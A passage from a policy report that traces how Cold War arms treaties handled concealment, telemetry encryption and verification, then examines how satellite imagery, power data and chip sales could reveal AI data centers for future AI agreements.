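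A U.S. complaint about a Soviet radar, raised late in the same session, got a quicker response. American receivers had picked up signals suggesting that the radar of the SA-5, a Soviet air-defense missile, was tracking ballistic missiles in flight. The ABM Treaty forbade testing air-defense radars in a missile-defense role. The Soviets denied doing so and said the radar was only taking measurements for the test range. The United States complained in February 1975 and detected no more of the activity after late that month. In this case too, the accused government changed its behavior without admitting a violation.

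### Coded signals from missile tests

Telemetry is the stream of measurements that a missile radios to its engineers during a test flight. Other countries can also receive it. Milburn and Watman gave the example of fuel-flow readings, which help analysts calculate a missile's range, launch weight and throw-weight (the weight of its warheads and the equipment that releases them). If the testers encrypt the signal, other countries still receive it but may be unable to read it.

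The Interim Agreement limited the number of launchers, so the United States could check most of it without telemetry. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) nevertheless reported a charge that the Soviets had broken the concealment rule by encrypting telemetry from tests of the SS-20. The agreement did not limit the SS-20, an intermediate-range missile, but critics feared that the Soviets could extend its range. According to the paper, American analysts later decoded the signals and concluded that the missile had flown with some 2,000 pounds of ballast, which the Soviets could replace with fuel. If so, encryption had delayed the analysts but not stopped them. The State Department held that encryption would breach the agreement if it impeded verification, and that so far it had not.

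SALT II made telemetry much more important because it limited the characteristics of missiles as well as their numbers. Each side could test and deploy only one new type of ICBM. It could modify existing types, but changing launch weight or throw-weight by more than 5 percent made a missile a new type. Analysts cannot determine these weights that precisely from photographs.

The negotiators reached a compromise, recorded in the common understandings in the American Presidency Project's text of the treaty. It allowed each party to transmit its test data however it liked and expressly permitted encryption, but it prohibited "deliberate denial of telemetric information" whenever the denial impeded verification of the treaty. Encryption was only one example of denial, so other ways of withholding the data, such as transmitting at very low power, could also break the rule.

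It was hard to say where permitted encryption ended. Suppose a missile sends 50 channels of measurements and the Soviets encrypt 30 of them. American analysts can no longer calculate its throw-weight, because they had relied on two of those 30. To complain precisely, the United States would have to name the two channels. The Soviets would then learn that American receivers could pick them up, that the analysts knew what each one measured, and that the Americans had no equally good way of getting the figure. The Soviets could leave those two readable and encrypt others that the Americans were using for different purposes. If the United States complained only in general terms, the Soviets could reply that they did not know which channels to leave open, which might be true.

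Graybeal told the senators that discussing telemetry would probably be among the most sensitive and dangerous tasks under SALT II, and he warned of a "slippery slope" toward revealing what the United States knew and which channels it needed. He still preferred general wording, even for telemetry, and was glad that the negotiators had not listed the channels.

Whether encryption impeded verification also depended on what other sensors the United States had. Radars, infrared telescopes and ships near the impact area also gathered data on Soviet tests. In 1979 the United States lost its monitoring stations in Iran, which had observed launches from the Soviet range at Tyuratam. Encryption that did little harm while those stations were working might have impeded verification once they were gone, even though the Soviets had changed nothing.

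### The findings of the 1980s

The two governments never ratified SALT II, so the understanding on telemetry rested on each side's pledge to observe the terms rather than on a binding treaty. The Reagan administration also used the SCC less than its predecessors had. A file list at the Ronald Reagan Library includes memos to the president from his secretary of state and his national security adviser about postponing a session. Everard writes in *Arms Control Discourse* that the commission's role was heavily downplayed throughout Reagan's first term, and that public allegations of cheating made useful talks there even harder.

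In January 1984 President Reagan sent Congress a report accusing the Soviet Union of breaking several arms control agreements. It found that the Soviets were deliberately impeding verification of SALT II by encrypting so much of the telemetry from their new ICBMs. It also found that the SS-25, a missile then in testing, was probably a second new type, which SALT II did not allow. A year later the administration dropped the word "probably" from that finding. The Soviets called the SS-25 a permitted modernization of an older missile, the SS-13. The two findings were connected, since unencrypted telemetry could have helped settle what the SS-25 weighed.

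The most obvious objection was legal, since Reagan's government had decided not to seek ratification of SALT II, the treaty it was accusing the Soviets of violating. The 1984 report argued that the Soviets had a legal obligation until 1981, because a state that has signed a treaty must not undermine it while ratification is pending. After that, it said, they had only a political commitment. Even that claim became harder to maintain after December 31, 1985, when the treaty would have expired if it had entered into force.

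The Soviets also objected on substance. They said that the treaty allowed encryption, and that if the United States was missing information it needed, it should say what. Washington refused, for the reason Graybeal had given in 1979. Outsiders therefore could not judge the finding, because the evidence for it was the gaps in American knowledge that the government most wanted to hide. The firmer finding on the SS-25 suggested that analysts had a fair idea of the missile's weight despite the encryption. Their knowledge makes the damage look smaller but does not refute the charge, since encryption can impede verification without preventing it.

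By 1988 American diplomats were handling compliance very differently than in 1975. *National Security Decision Directive 313*, in Foreign Relations of the United States, contains their instructions for that year's review of the ABM Treaty. The main issue was a large radar near Krasnoyarsk. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's periphery, facing outward, but this one was more than 700 kilometers from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory. The Soviets said it tracked objects in space. The delegation was to read out statements approved in Washington, avoid technical discussion, and ask only how the Soviets would correct their violations. It was also to say that a second SCC session that year was unnecessary. The United States had been content in 1975 when a practice stopped, but now it wanted the Soviets to demolish the radar's buildings and blow up their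 foundations.

The Krasnoyarsk radar was in plain view, so the two sides argued about its purpose rather than about concealment. In 1989, after six years of American protests, the Soviet government admitted that the radar violated the treaty and agreed to dismantle it. This suggests that public accusation can also work, although Soviet policy had changed so much under Mikhail Gorbachev that the protests may not have contributed much.

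### The argument over "adequate" verification

Critics of SALT thought that nobody could enforce the concealment rule. Melvin Laird, a former defense secretary, wrote in *Reader's Digest* that the Soviets had repeatedly and flagrantly violated their agreements. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance answered in a February 1978 report to the Senate. According to *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*, a press account from that month, the report found that the Soviets had taken full advantage of the loopholes in SALT I but had committed no clear-cut violation. Graybeal thought that Laird had stretched the facts. The only clear breach he knew of was that the Soviets had finished dismantling 41 old launchers late, which violated the SCC's own procedures.

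The Heritage Foundation made a subtler argument than Laird. It conceded that much Soviet conduct was legal, or nearly so, and saw that as the problem. It argued that the Soviets had kept the treaty's language vague where they had new weapons coming, and that the United States trapped itself by answering a political challenge with legal arguments. In its view, small evasions could together shift the military balance before any one of them justified leaving the treaty.

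Defenders replied that verification only had to be "adequate". Milburn and Watman defined this as a chance of timely discovery high enough to deter a significant violation, and they offered some arithmetic. A new weapon goes through development, testing, production and deployment. If the United States had only a 50 percent chance of noticing each stage, the chance of missing all four would be

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.06

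or about 6 percent. The calculation assumes that the four chances are independent, but a government that sets out to hide a weapon will try to hide every stage. If concealment cut the chance of noticing each stage to 20 percent, the chance of missing all four would rise to 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. The reassuring figure therefore holds only while concealment stays limited.

The rule against concealment gave the United States a right to ask the Soviets about suspected concealment. Buchheim explained that every question in the SCC had to relate to the terms of an agreement. An American could not just tell the Soviets that he would like to know what they were doing somewhere, "because that would lead to madness". Without the rule, the United States would have had no basis for asking about a net at a test range. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence similarly noted that SALT II still permitted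 measures "short of 'deliberate concealment'" that could impede monitoring, but that without the treaty the Soviets would be free to hide whatever they liked.

The defenders have the stronger argument about covers. A complaint about a net or a shelter revealed little except that a satellite had photographed it, and the accused side could easily remove the cover without admitting fault. In each cover dispute that the United States later described, the accused side removed or reduced at least some of what the other had objected to. Telemetry fits the critics' view much better. The accuser could not say exactly what data it was missing, and the accused had military reasons to keep the data secret. When the two governments negotiated START, they stopped trying to define when encryption impedes verification and banned most of it outright.

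## What later treaties let states hide and what they had to show

START I, signed in July 1991, also let each side hide where many of its missiles were at a given moment, as long as the other side could still check how many it had. American planners had worked out much of this idea by 1979 for a missile they wanted to move among thousands of concrete shelters.

### Hiding the number and hiding the location

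A country that hides how many weapons it has can exceed a treaty limit unnoticed, while hiding where they are protects them from attack. If Moscow knows that the United States has 200 missiles but not where they are, it can verify compliance with the limit but cannot plan a strike that is sure to destroy them all. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment considered this protection good for arms control in *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options* (1981). If both sides are confident that the missiles would survive an attack, neither has much reason to fire first in a crisis.

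The distinction between counting missiles and locating them made no difference for silos, because any photograph used to count silos also showed where they were. It already worked for missile submarines, which analysts could count in port from satellite photographs but nobody could find on patrol. The Pentagon wanted a land-based missile that could also be counted but not located.

### Two hundred missiles in 4,600 shelters

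That missile was the MX, a large ICBM designed to carry ten warheads. Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to destroy silos. *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing* (Soule and Davison, 1979), a Congressional Budget Office paper, reports that the Soviet Union was expected to be able to destroy more than 90 percent of the 1,054 American land-based missiles by the early to middle 1980s. The Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980) compares thirty ways of basing missiles, including ships, tunnels and dirigibles. In September 1979 President Carter chose to move the missiles among a larger number of shelters in the valleys of Nevada and Utah, so that the Soviet Union would not know which shelters held them.

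The plan called for 200 missiles and 4,600 shelters. Each missile would have its own cluster of 23 shelters, an average of 6,000 feet apart, according to *The MX Weapon System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. At that distance, a warhead that destroyed one shelter would probably leave its neighbors intact.

An attacker who did not know which shelter held the missile would have to hit all 23 to be sure of destroying it. To be sure of destroying the whole force, it would need

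200 × 23 = 4,600 warheads,

assuming that each warhead always destroyed the shelter it was aimed at. With 2,300 warheads, it could expect to destroy about 100 missiles. If the same 200 missiles had stood in known silos, 200 warheads would have been enough. Another way to see the difference is to count American warheads lost for each Soviet warhead fired. A hit on a known silo would destroy ten, while a hit on a random shelter would destroy 10/23 on average, or less than half of one.

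This protection depended on how many warheads the Soviet Union had. Soule and Davison estimated that a similar system, designed so that 1,000 American warheads would survive an attack, would cost about $35 billion in 1980 dollars if the Soviets had 5,928 warheads on their multiple-warhead ICBMs. It would cost $48 billion if they had 15,000 and $27 billion if a future treaty limited them to 3,900. The United States therefore had a strong interest in a verifiable limit on Soviet warheads, even though it was trying to hide its own missiles.

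The transporter's movements had to look the same whether or not it was carrying a missile. Under the plan Time described in 1979, a huge transporter would stop at a shelter's entrance and deposit a missile, remove one, or wait for as long as either job would take. A second vehicle would cover it so that satellites could not see which it did. When the transporter dropped off a missile, it would pick up 96 tons of weights so that the rumble of its wheels would not reveal it was empty. It would also carry equipment that gave off as much heat and gamma radiation as a real missile. In 1980 the Pentagon redesigned the vehicles and decided to build dummy loads, but kept the principle.

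### How the Soviets were to count them

The main check was at the entrance to the deployment area. Crews would assemble the missiles and launchers at a separate site, in view of satellites, then take each missile to its cluster along a special road strong and wide enough for the enormous transporter. In the railroad version that Soule and Davison described, the missiles would take several days to pass through this "choke point". GAO added that barriers would separate each cluster from the road. Crews would have to remove a barrier to bring in another missile, and removing it would leave a visible trace. Soviet analysts who had counted 200 missiles going in would know there were 200 inside, but not which shelters held them.

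The second check would let satellites photograph the inside of the shelters. Each roof would have two view ports under five feet of earth, and crews would uncover them at least once a year. In a cluster that complied, the photographs would show one missile and 22 shelters without one. They would also show where the missile was, but once crews closed the ports, the transporter could visit the shelters again and make the photographs useless for aiming. In the 1979 design, the track around each cluster was 10 to 15 miles long and the transporter moved at 5 miles an hour, so a full circuit would take two to three hours, plus stops.

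It was difficult to choose how many clusters to open at once. Opening all 4,600 shelters together, which *Time* described as possible, would have prevented the United States from moving a missile out of a shelter just before the satellite observed it and putting it back afterward. But it would also have exposed the entire force for several hours. Opening one cluster at a time would have exposed only one missile in 200, but barriers between clusters would then have been essential to stop crews from moving surplus missiles from cluster to cluster ahead of the inspection.

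Officials disagreed about whether the ports were necessary. Soule and Davison reported that the administration apparently did not consider the choke point sufficient by itself. GAO thought controlled assembly should prevent undetected deployments and recommended that the Pentagon reconsider the ports and some other extra features, which together cost about $1 billion. The Pentagon also saw them as a precedent, because the United States wanted to be able to demand similar openness if the Soviets built a mobile missile of their own.

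Carter announced that the system was both "survivable" and "verifiable" in a clip shown in Bill Moyers Journal's *The MX Debate*. The public could not fully assess whether it was verifiable, because the Pentagon omitted the classified details of verification from its 1980 comparison.

### Spare shelters and other objections

The shuffling was deliberate and meant to defeat Soviet satellites. But SALT II forbade concealment meant to hinder *verification*, and the treaty limited how many missiles each side had, not where they were. If the choke point and the ports worked, the hiding would not impede any check the treaty required. This was probably the best American defense, though it depended on both sides accepting that the treaty did not cover a missile's position.

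The Soviets raised a different legal objection, arguing that the shelters were new fixed ICBM launchers, which SALT II banned. The United States answered that a shelter could not fire a missile without the separate launcher inside it. Soule and Davison cited a report that Moscow objected to vertical shelters but might accept horizontal ones. *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options* later described the Soviet objection as applying to shelters in general.

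The more serious problem was breakout. With 200 missiles in 4,600 shelters, 4,400 shelters would always be spare, with roads, power and crews already in place. A country that had stockpiled missiles could openly leave the treaty and quickly fill the spare shelters. It might also secretly add a few missiles, which would be very hard to detect afterward. The Office of Technology Assessment worried most about a Soviet copy of the system, since the Soviet Union was better placed to build missiles in secret. Soule and Davison suggested that monitoring production would be the best safeguard against secret stockpiles but doubted that Moscow would accept such intrusive monitoring.

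For some weapons, a state could not reveal the number without also revealing the location. The Office of Technology Assessment considered putting MX missiles on surface ships. For satellites to count them, the ships would have to look different from other ships, which would also help the Soviet navy find and follow them. SALT II banned ballistic missiles on surface ships because the negotiators could not solve this problem. Data centers present a similar one because their buildings stay in one place for years, so a rival that can count them usually knows where to strike them too.

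The United States never tested the shelter plan, which President Reagan dropped in October 1981. When a reporter asked whether he had rejected it because Carter had proposed it, Reagan said no and pointed to a thorough study of all the proposals (Reagan Library transcript, 1981). The United States eventually put 50 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos, where the Soviet Union could count and target them. The idea of counting weapons without fixing their locations survived in later treaties, mostly because the Soviet Union built mobile missiles.

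### The word "deliberate" disappears

The INF Treaty of 1987 was the first US-Soviet missile treaty to allow extensive on-site inspection. President Reagan's message to the Senate, reproduced in FAS's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*, also listed continuous monitoring of certain facilities and a much fuller exchange of data. The treaty kept the ban on concealment, but in a different form.

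Article XII of the INF Treaty (Reagan Library, 1987) forbids concealment measures that impede verification by national technical means, without using the word "deliberate". Article IX of START I (U.S. Department of State, *START Treaty*) and Article X of New START (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, 2010) also omit the word. An accuser no longer had to show why the other side had concealed something, only that the concealment impeded verification.

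A rule that ignored intent would have banned many ordinary covers, so the negotiators wrote exceptions. The INF Treaty allowed cover within deployment areas if it was associated with normal training, maintenance and operations. START I exempted "cover or concealment practices at ICBM bases and deployment areas", without requiring them to be normal. New START exempted such practices at ICBM bases but did not mention deployment areas. All three allowed environmental shelters, which protect missiles or launchers from the weather. These exceptions replaced the 1972 exemption for practices already in use, so new practices could also qualify.

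START I would have settled the argument over the Minuteman shelters in favor of the United States because, unlike SALT II, it allowed environmental shelters over silos even if they blocked a satellite's view. Inspectors could now visit the base, which made this less of a concession. But START I was stricter about test ranges, where it forbade hiding missiles, mobile launchers, or the association between a missile and its launcher during testing.

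| | INF Treaty (1987) | START I (1991) | New START (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where cover was allowed | Deployment areas, for normal activities | ICBM bases and deployment areas | ICBM bases |
| Environmental shelters | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Displays on request | 6 a year | 7 a year | None |
| Deadline to begin a display | 6 hours after the request | 12 hours after the request | None |
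| End of a display | 12 hours after the request | 18 hours after the request | None |
| Missile-test data | No separate rule | Open broadcast, with exceptions for up to 11 tests a year | Exchange for up to 5 launches a year |

### Opening the roofs on request

The displays were cooperative measures, which are steps a state takes to make its forces easier to observe. Under the INF Treaty they applied to bases for road-mobile ICBMs, in practice the Soviet SS-25. The treaty allowed the SS-25, but the Soviets could have used its bases to hide the SS-20, a similar-looking missile with a shorter range that the treaty banned. On request, the Soviets had to open the roofs of all the launcher garages at a base and bring the missiles out on their launchers. Requests could cover only one base at a time, and the right to make them lasted three years at most, so it lapsed by June 1991, shortly before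 the signing of START I.

START I again required displays and extended them to trains that carried missiles and to heavy bombers. Each side could make seven requests a year, but no more than two for the same air base, train parking site or road-mobile ICBM base. A bomber request covered one air base, and a train request covered up to eight parking sites, with no more than two in any one rail garrison. For road-mobile missiles, the host had to open the garage roofs in the areas named in the request and park the launchers beside the garages or halfway out of them.

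A single request could cover areas at only one ICBM base, and those areas could house no more than 10 percent of a country's deployed road-mobile launchers. If a side used all seven of its yearly requests on these launchers and never repeated an area, it could check areas that housed up to 70 percent of them over the year. But each display left out at least 90 percent of the launchers.

Both treaties guaranteed six hours of open view, which gave satellites a reasonable chance of passing overhead. But the notice was long enough to allow cheating, since a crew could drive a surplus launcher a long way in the 12 hours that START I allowed. The displays therefore worked as spot checks alongside other rules. START I limited the garages in each area so that they could not hold more launchers than the country had declared there. Every missile for a mobile launcher carried a unique identifier. Inspectors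 could continuously monitor the plants that produced these missiles, a right that Soule and Davison had expected to be difficult to obtain. They could also visit certain suspect sites to look for covert assembly.

### The right to disappear

START I required road-mobile launchers to be based in restricted areas of no more than 5 square kilometers, with at most ten launchers in each. Each restricted area lay inside a deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometers, nearly the size of Greece. Launchers could leave their restricted areas for routine movements and hide in the deployment area, where the exception for concealment applied.

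This made the launchers easy to count in peacetime and, while they were at home, fairly easy to destroy. A country could keep 300 of them in 30 restricted areas covering at most 150 square kilometers in total. The treaty compensated by giving countries a right to disperse their forces in a crisis. Article XIV did not limit the number of "operational dispersals", how long they lasted, or how many mobile launchers, submarines and bombers took part. During a dispersal, a country could suspend inspections, displays and most notifications. It had to resume notifications within three days of declaring the dispersal over, and inspections and displays a day later. The other side could then make two extra requests for displays within 30 days.

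This was a large gap in verification at the time when the two sides would trust each other least. It would have been hard to close, because a country that could not disperse its missiles in a crisis might have been tempted to fire them first. The treaty did limit exercises. Each side could hold only two in any two calendar years, and each could last no more than 30 days. Afterward, inspectors could check that the launchers at a base, plus those still away, did not exceed the declared number.

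START I also let states harden their silos and hide their submarines at sea. It counted a new silo once crews had dug it and poured the concrete, or 12 months after digging began, whichever came first, but it set no limit on the silo's strength. It counted a submarine's launchers when the submarine was first launched, but did not require submarines to surface on request or report their positions at sea. The closest it came to banning hardening was a promise not to have underground facilities that missile submarines could enter. Such a tunnel would have protected submarines from attack and also hidden them in port, where the other side expected to count them.

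These treaties restricted hiding mainly where it would have made counting harder. None required a country to leave its forces generally open to attack, so they are an awkward precedent for agreements that would keep AI sites vulnerable.

### Why START I opened up missile tests

START I relied on test data even more than SALT II did. It limited the total throw-weight of each side's deployed ballistic missiles to 3,600 metric tons and counted warheads by missile type. A new type normally counted as carrying the largest number of warheads it had been tested with, and simulated releases also counted. If a missile released six warheads in a test and simulated releasing four more, telemetry could help reveal those four.

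A formula also set a minimum for many new types of missile. Negotiators multiplied the throw-weight by 0.4, divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on that type, and took the nearest whole number below the result. Suppose a missile has a throw-weight of 4,000 kilograms and its lightest warhead weighs 180:

0.4 × 4,000 ÷ 180 ≈ 8.9

The missile then counts as carrying at least eight warheads, even if no test has released more than six. A country that could hide its test data might have argued for a lower count.

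Article X required each side to broadcast all the measurements a missile made during a flight test. It banned encryption, jamming, narrow radio beams that only the tester could receive, and capsules that stored the data for later recovery. After each test, the tester had to hand over tapes of the broadcast and information for interpreting them. The treaty let the tester choose what to measure, so the other side might not get every figure it wanted.

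This improved on the SALT II compromise because an accuser no longer had to reveal which channels it needed. Encrypting a signal outside the exceptions was itself a violation, whether or not anyone had lost useful information.

The exceptions were fairly generous. Each side could withhold data by encrypting it or using a capsule on up to 11 test flights a year. No more than four of these could involve any one type of missile that had been tested with a mechanism for releasing warheads. A flight that used both methods counted as two. A country that flew 30 tests in a year could therefore have withheld data from about a third of them, but it could not have done so for every test of a new multiple-warhead missile unless there were very few.

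New START replaced this system with a modest exchange. Each year the two sides shared telemetry on an equal number of launches, up to five each, and the launching side chose which ones. They could encrypt the telemetry from their other launches. The treaty did not limit throw-weight, and it counted the warheads actually on deployed missiles instead of assigning a number to each type. Inspectors could check those warheads at the bases, so telemetry mattered much less for verification and mainly gave each side some insight into the other's missiles. New START also dropped displays on request and relied on up to 18 inspections a year, regular data exchanges, and unique identifiers on every missile and heavy bomber.

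### What ended in February 2026

Much of New START had stopped working before it expired on February 5, 2026. The parties paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation but promised to keep to the numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and later withheld its own data and telemetry in response. For the treaty's last three years, each side had to rely mainly on its own satellites and other sensors to check the other, so the duties in Article X probably mattered more than the negotiators had expected.

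Those duties ended with the treaty. Russia's offer to extend the numerical limits would not have preserved the duties even if Washington had accepted it. No new agreement between the two countries has replaced the ban on concealment or the general promise not to interfere with national technical means. Russia could now put nets over a missile base, or the United States could encrypt all its test data, without breaking an arms control treaty between them. A 1988 agreement on notifying each other of missile launches did not depend on New START, but it does not deal with concealment.

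One narrow non-interference clause did not expire with New START. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in 1974 and in force since 1990, limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons and forbids interference with the national technical means used to check that limit. It renews every five years unless a party gives notice. The treaty does not ban concealment or protect satellites when they are counting missiles. But the same satellite may also monitor nuclear tests, so a country that blinded it could still be accused of violating the treaty.

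## What outsiders can see of an AI data center

The value of a rule against hiding things from satellites depends on what satellites can see. By 1972, American analysts had been counting Soviet silos for years, so they had a good idea of what the rule protected. No similar public record exists for AI data centers. The public evidence comes from researchers who buy commercial satellite images, read building permits and add up chip sales. Intelligence agencies have better sensors and more sources, so this evidence probably understates what a government could detect.

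Outsiders can find the largest sites. Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, a public database from a nonprofit research institute, lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, with computing equipment that can draw 946 megawatts. It is much less clear how small a site must be to look like any other building, or how much an owner could deliberately hide.

### Buildings and cooling equipment

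Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which the owner has to remove from the building. At most large sites the cooling equipment stands on the roof or along the walls, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the database describes three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a building of similar size with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

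Researchers usually start with a lead. After Epoch AI's staff read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings there because the buildings matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana. A treaty verifier might have to search a whole country without such a lead.

The cooling equipment also helps researchers estimate a site's power use, and from that its computing capacity and cost, as Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts this into a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for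 the building gives a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. At the industry's standard conversions of 3 gallons a minute per ton of cooling and 4,396 watts per ton, that comes to almost the same figure:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 megawatts

Researchers then estimate the number of chips by subtracting the heat from lighting and power supplies and dividing the remainder by the power that each chip and its share of the server need. Satellite images don't show which chips are inside, so Epoch AI infers the type from what the owner was buying at the time.

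Most estimates are rougher than this one. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it puts at 100 megawatts probably has between 70 and 140. The Interim Agreement limited the growth of silos to 10 or 15 percent. Estimates based on counting cooling fans are too imprecise to enforce such a tight limit on computing power.

Some sites are hard to interpret even though nobody is hiding them. Epoch AI's staff once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and their model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans when seen from above but can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. In China, substations are often inside their own buildings.

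In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips at a site, their type or their power use. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that cameras cannot see the chips, but considers images useful for checking construction and roughly estimating capacity. Epoch AI's work suggests that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about power use. They still have a point about chip types, which outsiders mostly have to guess.

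Construction gives analysts more chances to notice a site. The largest data centers now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. During that time, satellites can photograph the cleared land, the roofs and the cooling equipment. The Federation of American Scientists compared such images with public announcements about two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, and found inconsistencies. But images go out of date quickly. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), which used images to confirm the locations of very large American sites, cautions that some new sites may not yet appear in the available images.

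### Heat

Thermal cameras can show whether a finished building is running. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images from space, published a 3.5-meter resolution image of a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas, that shows activity at its cooling systems and substations. The site uses about 700 megawatts, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. AI chips would give off the same kind of heat, so a thermal image alone could not distinguish AI computing from bitcoin mining. The site is also a very easy target because it is far larger than the sites that are hard to find.

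Free satellite images may also help. HAQAST (2025), a NASA air-quality science team, has studied whether the thermal sensor on the public Landsat 8 satellite can measure the temperature of a data center in Atlanta. The work is exploratory and does not establish a minimum size for detection.

### Power supply

Satellites can often photograph the substation, power lines or gas turbines that supply a large site. Documents add detail where governments publish them. American data centers normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, which list the number of generators and how much power each can supply. A closed country would not have to publish anything similar.

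Electricity records could help find sites that look ordinary from above. A data center draws a high, steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw high, steady loads, which makes data centers harder to identify. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of about 75 megawatts each. There are also many ordinary data centers. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 had more than 0.1 megawatts.

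A steady electrical load can narrow a search but cannot show that a site runs AI. Records of electricity use belong to the utility, so a rival would need the host country's cooperation or a spy to get them. In a treaty, sharing them would probably count as a cooperative measure.

### The 10-megawatt line

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) tried to work out how small a site can be before these methods fail. They compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and sorted the enforcement measures into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from forbidden uses, keeping new chips from reaching unmonitored sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. They concluded that finding hidden chips would be the first task to become unworkable as the computing power needed for a violation fell.

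They did not run a detection experiment. Their argument about satellites relies mainly on cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. It needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are rare on buildings of that size. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. Smaller sites use more ordinary cooling equipment.

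| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | Detection if nobody hides the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for the building's size | Mostly possible |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Infeasible from the building's appearance |

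The only direct test they cite is Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that tries to recognize data centers in satellite images. It recognized every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

Four sites are too few to establish a limit. Even a program that could recognize half of all small data centers would miss all four one time in 16. The sample apparently included nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the results would fit a cutoff anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 figure depends on a single analysis and that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort.

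A nationwide search would also produce false alarms. If a program wrongly flagged one building in 1,000, a country with a million large buildings would yield about 1,000 false leads. Analysts would have to check each one with better images or other evidence.

The limit is also easier to state in megawatts than in H100-equivalents, because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its estimates of chip ownership uses figures from the cloud company CoreWeave that work out to about 1,470 watts per H100, including the rest of the computing equipment. At that rate, 10 megawatts can run about 6,800 H100s, but at Colossus 2's ratio of computing to power, it would support almost 12,000 H100-equivalents. Sites just below the detection limit will become more capable as chips improve.

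All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider one of 100,000 difficult to conceal. This is their judgment rather than a measurement, and they say active concealment needs more study. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser judge underwater sites a comparatively unlikely way to evade a treaty and consider construction and maintenance the easiest stages to observe.

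How much this matters depends on what a treaty forbids. Four of the eight proposals set a strict limit on the computing used to train one model, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100-equivalents, each running at 40 percent of its peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. It would reach the lowest limit in

10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 250,000 seconds,

or about three days. It would need about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations and nearly eight years to reach 10²⁷. Satellites could therefore give useful support to the highest limit but very little to the lowest. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect the limits to fall over time, because better algorithms will let developers reach dangerous capabilities with less computing.

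### Counting chips from sales records

Most makers of advanced AI chips publish their revenue, so analysts can estimate how many chips exist and who bought them, even if no satellite has found the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, leaving 4.5 million without an identified owner.

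These figures are in H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google's holdings as about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total.

It would be a mistake to treat the 4.5 million as an estimate of hidden chips. The traced total covers just seven companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, which comes to about 14.3 million H100-equivalents. CoreWeave had about 0.85 million and xAI, now part of SpaceX, about 0.55 million:

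14.3 + 0.85 + 0.55 = 15.7 million

Of the remainder, about 1.1 million H100-equivalents belong to Chinese customers, whom Epoch AI counts as one group. The other 3.4 million probably belong mostly to smaller cloud companies, some of which take part in national AI projects outside the United States. Epoch AI's "other" category also includes Tesla, which told investors in 2025 that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents.

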